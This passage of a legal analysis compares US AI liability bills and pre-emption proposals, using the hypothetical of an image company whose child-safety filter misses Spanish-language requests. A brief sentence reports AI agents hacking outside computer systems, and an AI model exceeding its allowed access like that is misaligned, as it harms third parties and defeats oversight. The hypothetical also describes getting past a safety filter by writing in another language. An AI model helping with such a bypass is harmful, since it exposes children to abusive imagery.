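| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional | Lack of reasonable care; none for a dangerous defect or broken promise | None; compliance with safety rules is only evidence | Victims and attorneys general |
| STOP CSAM Act | Online services; app stores for promoting or aiding offences | Personal injury connected with CSAM and related offences | Recklessness | Prompt removal, for hosting claims | Victims |
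| RISE Act | Protects developers | Errors in professional work | Recklessness | Published documents and disclosure of known failures | No new right to sue |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects developers of the largest models | Catastrophes | Recklessness | Published protocol and report | No new right to sue |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophes | Lack of reasonable care | None | State attorney general |

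### A developer that publishes its tests and ships a known weakness

Suppose the small image company claims in a published report that its filter blocks 98% of attempts to undress children. A week before launch, an engineer discovers that the filter doesn't screen requests in Spanish. The chief executive reads her note, launches on schedule and leaves the report unchanged. The neighbour then gets the girl's picture by writing his request in Spanish.

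Under the AI LEAD Act, publishing the tests would not protect the company and might hurt it. The engineer's note is strong evidence of carelessness, and a filter that works in Spanish is an obvious alternative design. The girl could also argue that the 98% figure was an express warranty, since that term includes any material "description relating to a covered product". She would not have to show that she had read the report, but she would have to prove that the broken warranty caused her harm. A company could avoid this claim by publishing nothing, which is an unfortunate incentive, or by publishing the Spanish results too.

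Publishing its tests would not protect the company under the STOP CSAM Act either. A jury could easily find the company reckless, because the chief executive knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it. The company might still defeat the hosting claim if it deleted the picture promptly.

The RISE Act would not apply, because the neighbour is not a professional serving a client. If instead a doctor relied on a medical AI product with a known weakness and a patient was injured, the developer's immunity would depend on whether it had disclosed the weakness and whether releasing the product was reckless. If the developer discovered the weakness after release, it would have 30 days to update its documents, but the bill would not require it to fix the product.

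SB 3444 would not protect the image company, because the girl's injury is not a critical harm. If the weakness had instead allowed terrorists to build a biological weapon with a very large model, the developer would have to show that it had followed its protocol and had not been reckless to be protected. It could lose that protection if it had knowingly released the model with that weakness.

Under the bill, a developer with a similar protocol is also "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" if it accepts certain EU safety requirements or signs a testing agreement with a federal agency. Because subsection (a) also contains the exception for recklessness, a reckless developer might claim that this provision protects it. A court would probably reject that argument, but clearer drafting would rule it out.

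### Federal efforts to override state law

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as Lawfare quotes it. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection, fraud and child safety, according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Jenner & Block compares the proposed protection to the one gun makers have by statute. Proskauer, another law firm, compares it to Section 230, although the White House framed its proposal as a limit on state penalties.

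The girl's case would depend largely on what "penalize" means. If it covers only fines, she could still sue for damages. If it also covers damages, the company would argue that she is trying to hold it liable for the neighbour's crime, and she would reply that she is suing over its own failure to include a safeguard. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) calls the boundary between these two kinds of liability a grey area.

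The exception for child safety laws would probably protect state rules on CSAM, but protections for adults would be less secure. Minnesota's ban on nudification technology is an obvious target for a legal challenge because it holds a company responsible for what its users do. A developer could similarly challenge an adult's claim under California's AB 621, at least where the claim is that the developer recklessly aided someone else.

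Congress has considered other versions. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks. Victims of abusive images might lose state claims and gain only a federal duty that did not cover their injuries. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear which state laws would survive.

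The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Congress does not appear to have enacted any general pre-emption of state AI laws by early December, so the state standards remain in force.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that, after AI agents hacked outside computer systems, Senator Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, the standard in the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley also sponsored. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also said that state tort law was flexible enough to deal with AI, which is a reason not to override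 it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, according to Latham & Watkins. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Whether safe harbours improve care

A safe harbour could offset the legal risk of testing by protecting companies that test their models and publish the results. VentureBeat (2025) described the RISE Act as the first stand-alone bill to combine such protection with a transparency requirement. Published results can also help other businesses, which could avoid a model with a weak filter or add a better filter themselves.

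Under SB 3444, a developer could meet the conditions without making its model any safer. It would choose its own risk thresholds, publish a "high-level summary" of its procedures and redact trade secrets. It would have to describe "potential actions" it might take if a model crossed a threshold, but would not have to commit to any of them. No outsider would have to check its tests. Once it had met the conditions, the developer could avoid liability for critical harms by staying just short of recklessness. Further spending on safety would then bring it little legal benefit, whereas under a negligence standard that spending could decide the case.

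Under the AI LEAD Act, a system that breaches an applicable safety rule is automatically defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Compliance is only evidence that a system is not defective, so a court can still find a defect. This is close to the approach in *The T.J. Hooper*, and it gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. But companies that comply cannot be sure they will avoid liability, which is hardest on small companies that have made an honest effort and cannot afford a trial.

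Voluntary promises can also serve as evidence. Roll Call reported that AI executives signed a White House commitment in September 2026 to safety values that included layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". The commitment does not give the girl a right to sue, but if a company that signed it had skipped those controls, her lawyers could use the promise to show what the company considered reasonable.

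A better safe harbour would depend on results. Congress could protect a company whose filter had passed an independent test, and end the protection if the company learned of a serious weakness and did not fix it by a deadline. The RISE Act's 30-day rule is similar but requires new documents instead of a repair. In the Spanish example, the company would have no protection if the rule also required it to fix weaknesses it knew about before launch. But someone would have to keep the test up to date, because companies could design their filters to pass it and users would soon find the requests it left out.
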